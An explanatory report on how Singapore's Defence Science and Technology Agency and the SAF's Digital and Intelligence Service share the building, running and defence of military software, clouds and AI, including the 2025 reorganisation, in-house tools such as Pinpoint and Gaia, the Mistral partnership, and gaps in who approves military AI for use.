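# Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and the Digital and Intelligence Service: who builds, runs and defends the military's digital systems

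## What are the two bodies, and how is the work formally divided between them?

The Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS) became the fourth service of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) on 28 October 2022, alongside the army, the navy and the air force. It gathers intelligence, runs the military's networks, defends them against cyberattack and writes some of the software that the other services use. The SAF answers to the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), which sets defence policy. MINDEF also has a civilian body, the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), whose engineers buy, design and integrate equipment ranging from submarines to cloud computing. Nearly all public information about how the DIS and DSTA divide their work on the military's digital systems comes from MINDEF, its ministers' speeches or the two bodies themselves.

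### DSTA and the Defence Technology Community

DSTA is more than two decades older than the Digital and Intelligence Service. Eight entities within MINDEF merged to form it on 15 March 2000, according to DSTA's *Two Awesome Decades of Defence Technology and Engineering*. The *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2000) lists the eight, including the ministry's procurement division, research directorate, lands and estates office, and two computing organisations, one of them for command, control, communications and computers (C4). So the ministry had moved much of its computer engineering into DSTA long before the SAF had a digital service.

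DSTA is a statutory board, a public body created by its own Act of Parliament, with a legal personality separate from its parent ministry. It can own property, sue, and sign contracts for itself or for the government. It is not independent in policy, because the minister may give it directions and assign it further functions. Section 6 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act* (2001, with amendments to 2018) lists twelve functions, two of which directly concern digital systems. DSTA is to manage the acquisition of C4 and simulation systems for MINDEF, "develop software" for them and give engineering support. It is also to acquire, develop and maintain the ministry's information technology, and to formulate standards. Nothing in section 6 reserves this work to DSTA, so the SAF could later build up its own software engineers without any change to that section.

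Procurement follows a fixed sequence. MINDEF and the SAF define what they need and seek approval for it. DSTA, which describes itself as their central procurement agency, then finds suppliers, invites and evaluates bids, obtains approval for the purchase and signs the contract. DSTA's anniversary page, *25 Years of Innovation*, covers a rifle for soldiers of typical Singaporean build, an underground ammunition store, stealth frigates, army command software and a cyber security operations centre. The page shows how broad DSTA's work is, but because it marks an anniversary, it is weak evidence of how well that work went. Only part of the agency does work that would also involve the DIS.

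DSTA belongs to a wider group that MINDEF calls the Defence Technology Community. MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology* lists seven members. Four are policy offices inside the ministry: one plans and manages research, one sets technology policy, one oversees local industry and procurement, and one handles collaboration with research institutions and foreign partners. The other three, which do technical work, are DSTA, DSO National Laboratories (Singapore's largest defence research organisation) and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which develops digital tools for cyber defence and counter-terrorism. MINDEF often writes that a DIS unit "partners" the Community without specifying which of the seven members it means, which makes official texts harder to understand.

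### Why the SAF created a fourth service

The SAF built the DIS on earlier organisations and schemes. It had run a "C4I community" (C4 plus intelligence) since 2012 and had added a Defence Cyber Organisation in 2017 to coordinate cybersecurity across the defence sector, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2 March 2022). A cyber scheme for conscripts followed in 2018 and a uniformed career track for C4 specialists in 2019.

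The same day, Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, told Parliament why this was not enough. His examples of the threat were the ransomware attack that caused fuel shortages on the American east coast, the hacking of payment systems at Iranian petrol stations, and Ukraine, which Russia had just invaded (*Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen, at the Committee*, 2022). He added that Singapore's intelligence sources had found no orchestrated campaign of this kind against the country.

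Those examples support stronger cyber defence, but not necessarily a new service. Ng's case for the service was organisational. The C4I community and its predecessors had been "supporting elements" to the other three services for over 20 years, while duties such as counter-terrorism had made intelligence staff directly responsible for results. He argued that a service of their own would make accountability clearer and improve recruitment and careers. It would also have to be much larger. If the existing digital force was a battalion, Ng reckoned, the SAF needed a few brigades or perhaps a division. He wanted data scientists, communications specialists, and people who knew psychology, linguistics, anthropology and geography.

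Parliament took up the legislation on 2 August 2022. One bill, the *Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Act 2022* (Parliament of Singapore, 2022), added the DIS to the SAF Act and its head to the Act's definition of a "Service Chief". The new chief gained a seat on the Armed Forces Council and legal powers to lead the service in conflict, according to *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading* (Ng, 2022). A second bill amended the Constitution so that the President would appoint this chief at her own discretion, as she did the chiefs of the army, navy and air force.

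The opposition Workers' Party supported the service but objected to the constitutional change. Pritam Singh, then leader of the opposition, devoted a separate speech to that change. Giam (2022), in *The SAF Bill*, called the service timely. Tan, in *The Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Bill*, also backed it but asked for clarification about its personnel, whom MINDEF proposed to find through recruitment, conversion of serving soldiers and professional partnerships.

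President Halimah Yacob inaugurated the DIS on 28 October 2022 and appointed Brigadier-General Lee Yi-Jin as its first chief. According to MINDEF's *Establishment of the Digital and Intelligence Service* (2022), Lee had commanded artillery and infantry units before becoming director of military intelligence and head of the C4I community. In that role, he designed the new service's structure. He was still chief of the DIS in November 2026.

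The foreign precedent Ng cited was Germany, whose armed forces created a Cyber and Information Domain Service in 2017. His only point of comparison was that both countries formed their service from existing units, which in Germany were a communications and information systems command and a geoinformation centre. The comparison does not show whether either service performs better than the units it replaced.

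Outside observers were broadly favourable when the DIS had only just started work. Shephard Media's *Singapore commissions its Digital Intelligence Service* described it as arguably the region's first service for digital, electronic and information warfare, handling threats that no service had been responsible for before. Analysts in South China Morning Post's *Singapore's new cyberdefence force* said the move might "raise eyebrows at first" but was forward-looking, and experts told The Japan Times (2022) that Japan could learn from it, even if it was unlikely to copy the model soon. Nearly four years later, RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, still treated the creation of the DIS mainly as a sign of how much weight the country gives to cyberspace in its defence.

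### From the 2022 structure to the 2025 reorganisation

At its founding, the DIS had a headquarters, three staff departments, four commands and a software unit, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), published on inauguration day. The staff departments covered intelligence, digital strategy and cybersecurity, and reported to both the DIS chief and the Chief of Defence Force, who heads the SAF. The Joint Intelligence Command produced intelligence. The SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force operated and protected the networks. The Digital Defence Command worked on protection against electronic attack and on soldiers' psychological resilience. The fourth command, for training, was only planned. The software unit, the Digital Ops-Tech Centre (DOTC), was not part of any command.

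In March 2025 MINDEF split the command that had both run and defended the networks. A new Defence Cyber Command (DCCOM) took over defending them. The rest of the old command became the SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command (SAFC4DC), which also absorbed the DOTC. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) is the source for the moves below.

| Unit | Before | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Staff | DIS staff department | DCCOM |
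| Cyber Defence Group | SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force | DCCOM |
| Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre | SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force | DCCOM |
| Cyber Protection Group | New | DCCOM |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Group | New | DCCOM |
| C4 Operations Group (runs the strategic networks) | SAF C4 Command/Cybersecurity Task Force | SAFC4DC |
| DOTC (in-house software) | Separate centre within the DIS | SAFC4DC |
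| Operations Support IT Group | Existing unit, earlier parent not given | SAFC4DC |
| SAF AI Centre | Existing unit from 2024, earlier parent not given | SAFC4DC |

Ng described the cyber side slightly differently at the inauguration, as a union of the Cybersecurity Task Force and the Defence Cyber Organisation. The Cyber Staff is most likely the Defence Cyber Organisation under a later name, since MINDEF gave both the job of leading and coordinating cybersecurity across the defence sector.

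MINDEF joined software and hardware under one command to speed up and integrate work across the SAF's whole "digital technology stack", from networks and machines to the applications that soldiers see. Previously, the DOTC's programmers and the people who ran the networks had separate chains of command below the DIS chief. An application that needed both groups presumably had to cross from one chain to the other, though MINDEF gave no example of a project that the old structure had delayed.

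In 2022 the Joint Digital and C4 Department, the staff department for digital strategy, wrote the SAF's digital master plan and governed the resources for it. MINDEF did not mention the department in the 2025 fact sheet, so it is unclear how the department now shares that work with a command whose mission includes digitalisation.

The training command took the longest to set up. MINDEF had expected to establish it in 2023, but the DIS inaugurated it on 6 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026), which gave no reason for the delay. The command trains people in intelligence, cybersecurity, C4, digital technology, electronic protection and information defence. Its three main units are an intelligence training institute, a cyber defence school and an advanced school that will work with universities, polytechnics and companies.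 Two of the intelligence institute's four components moved from the SAF's military intelligence institute, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报* (2026). The other two, for intelligence technology and for open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information), should open in April 2027.

### The two workforces

DSTA employs civilians, whom it describes as engineers and IT professionals. MINDEF's often-repeated figure of 5,000 scientists and engineers covers the whole Defence Technology Community and the SAF's own engineers, not just DSTA.

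Uniformed specialists in the DIS write software and defend networks as C4 experts, analyse intelligence, or keep communications and sensors running as systems engineers. Civilian ministry staff work beside them, including cyber experts whom MINDEF calls the counterparts of the uniformed C4 experts.

The third group is conscripts. Men in Singapore normally serve about two years, but those on the DIS's work-learn schemes serve longer and earn university credits. Digital specialists serve four years, build software and AI applications, and leave with half the credits for a degree at Nanyang Technological University, which they can finish in another two years. Cyber specialists serve three or four years and take modules from the Singapore Institute of Technology and the National University of Singapore.

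The last group is operationally ready national servicemen, or NSmen, the reservists who return for training after their full-time service. Under the Enhanced Expertise Deployment Scheme, the SAF places them according to their civilian skills, so an NSman who works in cybersecurity can join one of the DIS's incident response teams. Ng (2025) announced in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at the Inauguration* that the SAF had deployed about 500 NSmen across the two new commands by March 2025. The scheme gives the DIS working professionals whom it probably could not hire at military pay. But NSmen come for short periods and conscripts leave after four years at most, so long-running systems must depend on regulars, the ministry's civilians and DSTA.

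### Where the formal line runs

In outline, the DIS raises, trains and sustains digital forces, operates the networks and sets the SAF's digital strategy, while DSTA engineers and acquires systems. This outline is an interpretation of several texts read together. In its fact sheets on the founding of the DIS and on the 2025 reorganisation, MINDEF did not name DSTA and referred only to the Defence Technology Community.

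According to the official texts, the Joint Digital and C4 Department was to work with the Community to "drive and develop the technical standards and governance for SAF digital products", so that the products would be secure and work with one another. DSTA's Act already gave it the job of formulating information technology standards for MINDEF, which makes it the obvious partner, though MINDEF did not say so or specify who decides if the two disagree.

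The two bodies' work also overlaps in software and networks. DSTA has a statutory function to develop software, and the DIS has its own software unit. The DIS's *Our Commands* credits SAFC4DC with building MINDEF and SAF networks, while DSTA lists among its achievements a broadband network it designed for SAF operations and delivered in 2005. MINDEF presents this overlap as intentional. It says that engineers and soldiers form new concepts together, which it calls "ops-tech integration", and that the SAF has moved from buying hardware to co-developing systems.

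Ng came closest to describing the DIS's role in his March 2025 speech. He argued that cloud computing, 5G and AI were useful, but that their sellers had large commercial interests at stake, and that MINDEF and the SAF must be "smart and sophisticated buyers" who do not fall for hype. The DIS's job was to guide the SAF in "applying the right tools for the appropriate task". This makes the DIS the informed customer, which knows what soldiers need and can tell whether a product meets that need, but not the purchaser. In the same speech, Ng named MINDEF and DSTA as the signatories of a recent cloud contract with the American company Oracle.

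Ng expected the public to hold the SAF accountable if an external aggressor disabled the country's digital backbone, "never mind the division of labour between agencies". He was talking about cyberattack, and did not address who is accountable when a system that the DIS recommended and DSTA bought fails without being attacked.

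## Who builds the software and runs the cloud platforms?

DSTA and the DIS both write software. The DIS's software unit, DOTC, is a small group of engineers, designers and product managers. DSTA has far more developers and also runs cloud platforms for MINDEF and the whole SAF.

### Engineers beside soldiers

Under the "ops-tech" method, engineers work beside operators, give them an early version, see where it fails and revise it while the operators are still there to try it again. In a conventional purchase, by contrast, soldiers state their requirements at the start and don't see the result until the end. DOTC describes its routine as finding the problem, making a quick prototype, building a minimum viable product (the simplest usable version) and improving it from continuous feedback.

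One example is a drone that DSTA took two years running to Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's largest overseas exercise, held every year in Queensland, Australia. In 2025 DSTA and the army tested a drone carrying a 5G base station, which gave troops a mobile network where none existed. A rope tied the drone to the ground and limited where they could use it. The SAF and DSTA removed the rope for 2026, according to *SAF puts mobile anti-drone system and airborne 5G network to the test* (Wong, 2026). The new version carries coverage up to 2 km from a base station and serves soldiers within 400 metres of the drone.

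DSTA also brought a system for detecting and jamming enemy drones, this time mounted on pickup trucks so it could work on the move. Soldiers told the engineers that it sometimes detected drones too late and that the terrain sometimes made them hard to follow. Wong's article is unusual in reporting such faults, as official accounts of ops-tech mostly list successes.

DSTA and the army created "ops-tech teams" for exercises and later made them a long-term arrangement, according to MINDEF. DSTA's chief executive, Ng Chad-Son, told the defence publication Janes that his engineers work inside SAF units in Singapore and on exercises abroad (Nishanth P, *Singapore's DSTA leverages industry partnerships to advance emerging defence technologies*).

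### The Digital Ops-Tech Centre

When MINDEF announced DOTC in June 2022, it wanted a "quick response force" for new digital requirements. The unit began as a small team late that year, spent its first year recruiting and training people and setting up its tools and working practices, and became operational in 2024. Colonel David Kok, its head at the time, gives this chronology in MINDEF's *The Digital Ops-Tech Centre Enhances In-House Software Engineering for the SAF* (2024).

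DOTC is still small. Its *Meet the Team* page, updated in August 2026, lists 36 people, 22 of them software engineers, though some staff may not be listed. It can also call on NSmen who write software in civilian life. Heng Chee How, the senior minister of state for defence who visited in October 2024, expected them to add to the developer teams or supply rare skills "in times of need".

DOTC is part of the DIS and has been within SAFC4DC since March 2025. It advertises a "100% in-house development team", which suggests that it does not use contractors or DSTA for its coding, although DOTC does not define the phrase. MINDEF's 2022 plan was for DOTC's experts to spend time with outside partners, including the Defence Technology Community, to which DSTA belongs. There is no published example of a DSTA engineer spending time at DOTC, but the staff page lists job titles without employers, so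 it would not show one. MINDEF, DSTA and the DIS have not publicly named any standing DSTA-DIS software team like the ones DSTA has with the army.

The unit's mission, as DOTC words it, is to make products that "drive new fighting concepts or enhance existing workflows". The four products that it advertises improve workflows:

- **Trackr** records whether soldiers have kept up the activities that acclimatise them to heat, a safety matter that units used to follow in spreadsheets. By June 2025 more than 30 units were using it for over 10,000 people, according to DOTC's *More Efficient Heat Acclimatisation Currency Tracking with Trackr* (2025).
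- **Pressify** stores articles for MINDEF and SAF staff. It suggests tags, writes summaries and translates foreign texts into English, as DOTC's *Pressify* explains.
- **Telepost** sends scheduled or personal messages through the Telegram app and reports which ones arrived. DOTC developed it with the navy after a hackathon, according to DOTC's *Telepost*.
- **Pinpoint** stores, searches and shares photographs and videos.

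Pinpoint is the best documented of the four. Public agencies and military units had kept their pictures in scattered folders with limited storage, and people often had to know a picture's file name to find it. DOTC's engineers developed Pinpoint with users from the SAF, MINDEF and other agencies and launched it in March 2024, according to DOTC's *Insights from Stack Conference 2024 on the Launch of Pinpoint* (2024). By October 2024, more than 300 units and agencies had joined. Demand therefore reached well beyond the military, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them used Pinpoint regularly.

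Its AI is fairly modest. DOTC's *Pinpoint* describes facial recognition that automatically tags ministers and other public leaders in pictures. Users then search by tags and filters. In October 2024 MINDEF said that semantic search and reverse image search were on their way. Semantic search looks for what a query means, so it does not need an exact tag. Reverse image search starts from a picture and could help agencies check where it came from. DOTC's description mentions neither, so it is unclear whether the unit has released them.

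DOTC first took part in Exercise Forging Sabre, a biennial exercise in finding and striking targets, in 2025. According to MINDEF, that edition ran from 6 to 21 September at Mountain Home Air Force Base in Idaho. DOTC adapted Pinpoint for the SAF Content Generation Hub, which was producing media for information operations and had to find usable footage quickly. This variant automatically processed large volumes of material from several sources. A product manager went to Idaho to fit the software into the hub's routine, while engineers in Singapore updated it during the exercise. DOTC (2025) reported faster production but published no timings.

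### DSTA's software and clouds

DSTA opened its Digital Factory for this kind of development in September 2020, before DOTC existed. According to MINDEF, project leads, developers and designers could build software there up to three times faster than before. The factory had produced six prototypes by March 2021. Koh Jin Hou, then its director, explained in DSTA's *Revolutionising Defence with Digitalisation* (2023) that users and developers designed products there together, using shared technical platforms so each team didn't have to build its own.

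DSTA also writes combat software of a kind that DOTC does not advertise. With the SAF, it developed the joint Command and Control Information System, which brings sensors and weapons into one picture and uses algorithms to match weapons to targets. A related system for the army uses cloud technology to share information. MINDEF (2024), a joint reply with DSTA to questions from Janes, describes both systems.

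The clouds grew from a 2021 MINDEF plan, under which less sensitive services would go on a MINDEF Commercial Cloud and classified work on a dedicated cloud inside the ministry's and the SAF's own premises. DSTA staff work on both. Smart Nation's *Tan Zi Ying (DSTA)* describes an engineer who designed databases for the commercial cloud on Amazon Web Services. Smart Nation's *Wong Sheng Ye (DSTA)* describes another who leads the move of SAF and DSTA application teams onto the classified cloud.

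The DIS has also worked with DSTA since 2022 to pilot the classified cloud, according to the joint reply to Janes. The reply is the most direct official statement that the two bodies work together on a digital platform, but it did not explain which of them did what. The DIS also adopts commercial technology itself. In DigiconAsia's *DIS recognized for driving open-source excellence in Singapore’s defense* (2025), the commander of SAFC4DC, Guo Jinghua, promised to integrate such products "into our environments". The article is about an award from Red Hat, a software company whose products the DIS uses, so it is poor evidence of how well the technology performs.

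Since about 2025, a Cloud and Platform Engineering team of roughly 85 people has brought DSTA's cloud work together. Koh, who now directs DSTA's enterprise cloud platform services, described the team in GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence tech agency bets on shared platforms to build resilient innovations*. Close to 100 product teams and around 1,000 developers have used the cloud environments. New teams once waited a few weeks for access. At best, they now get it in a day and have a product in use within three months after that. The engineering team also measures user satisfaction, reliability and whether systems go live on time, but Koh gave no results for these.

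He calls the route that software takes through the clouds "code low, deploy high", where "low" and "high" seem to refer to levels of security:

1. A product team starts on the commercial cloud. There it can use frontier AI models and rented software tools to generate code, check its quality, analyse its security and automate routine engineering.
2. The team's software and its engineering patterns go through validation.
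3. The code crosses "controlled data bridge mechanisms" into the on-premise environment, which DSTA has adapted for mission-critical systems.
4. DSTA specialists advise the team on architecture, deployment, security and operations, so that it does not have to approach several offices separately.

Developers can use the newest AI tools without connecting a classified network to them, because the code moves into that network while the classified data stays inside it. But developers on the commercial cloud presumably cannot test their work on real classified data, so some faults will appear only after the transfer. A hidden flaw in AI-written code could also cross the bridge into an important system, and Koh did not describe the checks there.

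An air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the internet, could bring some of those AI tools inside. DSTA's March 2025 contract with Oracle is for such a cloud. Oracle (2025) promised the same services as in its public cloud and said that the DIS could use them to develop and deploy AI faster. Ng Chad-Son called the arrangement a "pilot collaboration", and the announcement included no price or opening date. The cloud was still "upcoming" when GovInsider interviewed Koh in 2026, and no published evidence yet shows the DIS using it.

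### The two bodies at Exercise Wallaby 2025

Both bodies sent engineers to Queensland in 2025, mostly to work with different people. DOTC's team, on its first Exercise Wallaby, had software engineers and one designer. They sat with intelligence analysts, watched them use software the SAF had written in-house, and released new features during the exercise. DOTC (2025) did not name the software or describe the features, which is unsurprising for intelligence work. Outsiders therefore have only the unit's word that the changes helped.

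DSTA trialled more than 20 new technology applications, many of them with army troops. DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025) describes a 50-drone swarm, a system that lets one operator control a formation of drones, and a larger drone that launches smaller ones in flight. Another program joined thousands of aerial photographs into a 3D map, covering an area 25 times larger in an hour than before. Engineers diagnosed problems and revised systems within days. DSTA did not say how many of the applications the SAF adopted.

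More than 100 engineers from DSTA, DSO and industry supported the integrated live firing, according to The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025). DOTC gave no headcount for its own work, but its whole published staff is about a third of that number. DOTC was improving software that analysts already used, whereas DSTA was often testing new hardware and software together, some of it with foreign companies.

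DSTA returned to Exercise Wallaby in 2026. It is unclear whether DOTC did too. DOTC's *News* had no item about that year's exercise by 23 October, when the exercise was still under way.

### Do two builders duplicate effort?

The Digital Factory and DOTC arguably overlap. The Digital Factory opened two years before DOTC and made a similar promise to build software quickly, with users helping to design it. Some of the products are also similar. In 2021 MINDEF expected 95 units to be using LEARNXP, a mobile app for running training from checklists and recording what happened. Yet units still tracked heat acclimatisation in spreadsheets until DOTC wrote Trackr. This may show that DOTC fills gaps left by others, but it is unclear why nobody extended LEARNXP instead, and MINDEF did not say who had built that app.

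The air force also has its own software team, RAiD, which Hirdaramani describes in *Singapore's GovTech partners with Air Force to support agile development*. The team works with GovTech, the civilian government's technology agency. Like DOTC, it makes everyday tools, including QualiFly, which logs engineers' qualifications, and an AI tool that uses training manuals to answer questions.

RAiD's experience suggests that a shortage of programmers was not the main constraint. RAiD worked with DSTA to clarify security policies and change the release process. According to a GovTech director who is also RAiD's chief product officer, this made QualiFly's deployment 300 times faster. He gave no starting time, so the figure is hard to interpret. But if approval was holding software back, a new team of developers would have faced the same delay.

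The main arguments for DOTC are control and speed. A commander can presumably move its engineers to an urgent problem without first arranging a contract or asking another agency for staff. The engineers can also work closely with intelligence analysts, whose material few outsiders are allowed to see. NSmen let the unit grow in a crisis. Having its own developers should also make the DIS better at judging what sellers offer, which is the role Ng Eng Hen gave it in procurement. Access to soldiers in the field is a weaker argument, because DSTA's civilians also work beside them and fix things within days.

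On balance, the case for a small in-house team looks stronger, though it is based more on plausible reasoning than on measurement. Neither body has published DOTC's costs or an example of an urgent problem it solved faster than DSTA could have. The team has only 22 engineers, compared with the roughly 1,000 developers who have used DSTA's clouds, so a few overlapping office tools probably waste little. Having every team run its own hosting, security checks and release process would cost much more.

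It therefore matters whether DOTC builds on DSTA's platforms, but no published source shows that it does. Pinpoint runs on the Government on Commercial Cloud, a platform for the wider public service, and may hold material only up to the "Restricted" level, according to GovTech's *Pinpoint FAQs*. That platform suits a product that civilian agencies share. DSTA's platforms are open to SAF product teams and offer them reusable components through an online marketplace, so DOTC could well be among the 100 teams. The software that DOTC improved at Wallaby may also need a more secure host than Pinpoint's. If so, the obvious candidate would be the classified cloud that the DIS and DSTA have piloted together.

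## Who develops the AI, and who answers for its safety?

The DIS and DSTA both develop AI for the SAF. The DIS has a dedicated unit, the SAF AI Centre. DSTA builds office assistants, analysis systems and drone software, often with DSO or a foreign company. Who is responsible for safety is less clear. MINDEF has published principles for military AI, but it does not appear to have said publicly who decides whether a system meets them.

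### The SAF AI Centre

The centre dates from 2024. MINDEF gave it three tasks: to "catalyse AI innovations", speed up AI adoption and grow the SAF's own expertise. The third fits the DIS's role as an informed buyer of technology.

Ng Eng Hen told an AI roundtable that one of the DIS's main priorities is to make the best use of new technology, "particularly AI", across all SAF operations (Ng, 2025, *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). The centre therefore works for the army, navy and air force as well as for the DIS.

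MINDEF has published little about the centre's daily work. The most detailed description is a recruitment notice, *AI Developer*, issued under the name of the Digital Ops Tech Centre (DOTC), which belongs to the same command. According to the notice, the centre was founded in August 2024, and its developers are to meet personnel from all four services, build models for their problems and fit those models into software the SAF already uses. A recruitment notice is poor evidence of what the centre has delivered, and MINDEF's fact sheet listed no finished systems.

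The DIS was working on AI before the centre existed. Tech Wire Asia reported that the DIS signed an agreement in 2023 with AI Singapore, a national programme for AI research and training. Guo Jinghua, who later commanded SAFC4DC, signed for the DIS. The head of AI Singapore's LearnAI division signed for the programme, which suggests that the agreement was largely about training people.

### What DSTA builds for the whole force

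Gaia, short for Generative AI Assistant, is DSTA's tool for staff across MINDEF and the SAF. It retrieves information and drafts reports and analysis, for example to help an official answer a policy question quickly. DSTA conceived and developed it in 2023 and first showed it to the press on 16 September 2025, according to Ng Wei Kai's Straits Times article *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF* (2025).

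Gaia relies on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to understand and write ordinary language. DSTA can swap one LLM for another to suit each use, a feature it also stressed in a statement quoted in Malay Mail's *Singapore's DSTA unveils Gaia, a generative AI tool to revolutionise defence capabilities* (2025). A fast model could handle simple searches and a stronger one the analysis, and DSTA does not have to rebuild Gaia whenever a better model comes out. But two models can answer the same question differently, so a test of one is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. DSTA plans to keep tuning Gaia with real data. It does not appear to have published which models Gaia uses, how many people use it or how often it makes mistakes.

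Other projects are closer to combat. DSTA and the French defence company Thales have a joint laboratory that develops AI for the SAF's existing combat systems, starting with drone defence and advanced sensors. In March 2025 DSTA and the air force began exploring how crewed and uncrewed aircraft could work together. They use Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, and planned a year of simulations, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. DSTA also sees a use for speech recognition, which lets soldiers enter information while holding their rifles.

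### The Mistral partnership

MINDEF, DSTA and DSO announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of LLMs, at the same time as the Anduril project. They wanted generative models that would help commanders interpret information and make decisions, for example in mission planning. Gayle Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said planners have to analyse vast amounts of data under severe time pressure. The models can run on the defence sector's own machines without an internet connection.

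The partners planned, among other things, to fine-tune Mistral's existing models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The models could learn local place names or military abbreviations this way, though the partners did not describe the examples they would use.

The partners also planned a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or part of a word. If a layer has eight experts and the router picks two, the other six are not used for that word. The model can therefore be much larger than an ordinary one without needing more computation per word. But it must usually keep all the experts in memory, which matters to a military that has to supply its own machines. Training determines what each expert handles, and the result seldom matches a human subject such as logistics.

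DSO and Mistral have since built such a model. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* is the main account of the work. DSO had been training its own language models for years but had no experience with mixture-of-experts models at scale. The two teams worked in a shared development environment, and some of the training text came through AI Singapore. According to Mistral, the model scored highest in its class on tests in Southeast Asian languages and was good enough for DSO's operational uses. Mistral published no scores, did not name the competing models and did not mention any SAF unit using the model.

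DSO says it aims to train models from scratch so that it can operate without any outside vendor. Hiring Mistral can still serve that aim if DSO keeps the know-how. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads DSO's language model research, said that published papers often lag behind what works in practice and that Mistral gave his team direct access to that practical knowledge. Building the next model alone would be a better test of DSO's independence. For now, DSO has started a second phase with Mistral, working on small reasoning models that can run on autonomous machines in the field.

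DSTA also expanded its own work with Mistral on 18 June 2026, according to DSTA's *News Releases*. The expansion covers AI agents, which use digital tools to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and models that combine vision and language to help drones navigate. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, DSTA contributes operational data, military uses and engineering, while Mistral contributes research and its underlying models. There is less news about the mission-planning tools. In April 2026, a short summary by Mistral (2026) still described them in terms of the original aims.

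The announcements do not list the DIS or its AI Centre as a partner, although either could be a user. But a month after the Mistral expansion, MINDEF's *DIS and DSTA Collaborate with IBM to Explore Quantum Computing* (2026) named both the DIS and DSTA as partners of the American company IBM in a project that also concerns mission planning.

### Advanced Analysis

The clearest official claim that the SAF uses language models in operations comes from a Defence Technology Prize for engineering that MINDEF gave the Advanced Analysis team on 1 October 2025. DSTA leads the team and DSO supports it. The team's system uses the best commercial products the team can find alongside tools it builds when nothing suitable is on the market. The system also combines AI and language models with "soft sciences like linguistics".

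MINDEF credited the system with faster insights, better use of resources and improved decisions, and said it was "deployed in operations" and had contributed to mission success. MINDEF gave no performance figures, so the citation is decent evidence that the system is in use, but not of how well it works.

In the citation, MINDEF named only itself and the SAF as users. The DIS is still a likely user, since the team's leader works on strategic communications at DSTA and Ng had listed linguistics among the skills the new service needed. If this guess is right, DSTA and DSO built one of the DIS's working AI systems, and the service's own AI Centre may have had little to do with it.

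### Four principles for military AI

In October 2021 Ng Eng Hen asked a conference whether militaries could tolerate AI mistakes that were statistically very rare but killed innocent people or had irreversible consequences. In the same speech, *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2021), he announced "preliminary" principles for the defence sector: AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. In September 2024 he restated the principles without the word "preliminary" and put accountability for outcomes at the top, in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024).

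*Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, a government paper for the United Nations, gives the fullest explanation of the principles. The government wrote them after consulting defence technologists, military planners, policy specialists and experts in international law, and linked each principle to a risk.

| Principle | Risk | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The AI behaves in ways that no one planned | Well-defined intended uses; developers and users are both responsible for outcomes |
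| Reliable | Errors or inaccurate output | Testing to a level that suits the intended use; as little unintended bias as possible; consistent output |
| Robust | Malicious actors exploit the AI | Design that anticipates cyberattacks and attacks on the AI itself; well-documented development, to help explain how the system works |
| Safe | The AI fails where safety is critical | Safety for the platform itself and for the people and equipment around it |

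The first principle affects the two bodies most directly. When DSTA builds a system and DIS analysts use it, both are responsible for what happens. Sensibly, neither can put all the blame on the other. But the government has not explained how they should divide the responsibility, and each could assume that the other had made the important checks. "Well-defined intended uses" is also a hard standard to apply to a general assistant such as Gaia, because people can ask it almost anything.

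Singapore has endorsed similar international commitments, including the US-initiated Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 and the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in Seoul. These set out good practice for states and leave each government to arrange its own approvals.

### Testing, approval and withdrawal

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Both are difficult for AI because much of its behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, and nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter.

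DSTA is working with companies, universities and researchers to develop verification and validation frameworks for autonomous systems that use AI, according to a March 2025 speech by Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister. GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* summarises the speech. DSTA does not seem to have published the frameworks. Heng's description fits drones better than it fits Gaia or Advanced Analysis, and it is unclear whether DSTA has equivalent frameworks for language models.

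The AI Centre is supposed to make sure that AI is safe as well as speed up its adoption. Its head, Shawn Kan, called the use of safe, reliable and robust AI across defence one of the centre's main areas of focus, GovInsider reported. The two aims can support each other, since soldiers will abandon tools they cannot trust, but they conflict when a commander wants a system before the tests are finished.

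No public document appears to name the person or body that approves an AI system for use in the SAF, or the one that can withdraw it. The closest is an answer to a parliamentary question about foreign drones. In *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*, Chan (2025) wrote that all equipment MINDEF buys is assessed for its suitability for the SAF, and that anything connected to military networks also gets a rigorous cybersecurity evaluation. He did not name the assessors in that part of his answer. Because he was writing about purchases, his answer may not cover a tool that DSTA or the AI Centre makes itself.

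Government-wide rules fill some of the gap. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament that public bodies must apply technical and contractual safeguards to AI chatbots according to how sensitive the data is. Those rules protect secrets but do not cover whether a model's advice is sound enough for a military plan.

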